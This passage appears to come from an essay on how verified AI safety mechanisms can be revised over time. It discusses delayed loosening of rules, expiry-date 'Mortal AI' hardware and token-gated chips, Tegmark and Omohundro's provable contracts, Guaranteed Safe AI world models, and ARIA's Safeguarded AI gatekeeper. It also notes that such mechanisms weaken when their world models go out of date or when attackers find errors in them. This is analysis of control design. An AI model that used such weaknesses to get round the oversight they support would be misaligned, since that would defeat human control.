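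Delays work better combined with the tightening rule. The core could apply stricter rules at once and make looser ones wait. A thief could then still stop the cars immediately, and the manufacturer would have to wait out the delay before undoing the damage, but nobody could remove a safeguard without the same delay.

Expiry dates force a review because the system shuts down if nobody renews it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest a "Mortal AI" whose hardware refuses to run it after a set date. They also describe chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens, which would let whoever issues the tokens shut down every system that depends on them. With an expiry date, the system also shuts down if the reviewers disagree, go out of business or miss the deadline. The scheme needs a reliable clock, and reviewers may start renewing out of habit without checking.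 The device must also enforce the date. PC firmware doesn't, so the expiry of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates didn't force anyone to act.

A safety core should keep running after it expires, because the car would lose its protection if the core stopped. It would be safer for the core to withdraw permission from the untrusted part, for example by limiting the car to walking speed until someone completes the review.

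### Revising the verified parts of provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only on hardware that requires a proof of safety for each program. The hardware enforces rules they call "provable contracts." Because conditions change, they add "provable meta-contracts," which control how people may create or modify other contracts, for instance through a vote. The highest meta-contract might contain basic human values that every contract must satisfy.

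They would let AI write programs and find the proofs, but never write the program that checks the proofs. People would need to understand only the specifications and the checker, which could be a few hundred lines long. This is a frozen root with replaceable layers, or close to it, since they give no procedure for revising the highest meta-contract or the checker. The lack of a procedure matters more for the meta-contract, because people have often changed their minds about basic values, while a checker for ordinary mathematics may never need to change.

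*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and his co-authors, sets out a more general scheme. It has a safety specification, a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a guarantee. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the verifier has to run again whenever the model changes.

The world model seems the most likely of the three parts to go out of date. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that a safety proof could lose relevance "when physics next gets revised". New physics is unlikely to matter for a car, but its world model also has to describe cyclists, road layouts and other vehicles' software, all of which could change within the car's lifetime.

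Dalrymple directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme began in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work behind a verified "gatekeeper". The planned tools include version control and proof checking, and ARIA expects AI assistants to help people write and review world models and specifications. ARIA thus treats revision as routine work for people with good tools. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that AI progress had "fundamentally altered" the programme's path, and that it would expand these tools instead of funding specialised AI systems to use them. The research plan needed a major revision in less than two years, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could write a lasting world model on the first attempt.

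*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is sceptical that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the physical world. Defenders reply that ordinary engineering standards won't be enough once powerful AI systems start attacking infrastructure, so proof is necessary even if difficult. But stronger attackers would also find errors in the world model faster, so its maintainers would have to revise it more often.
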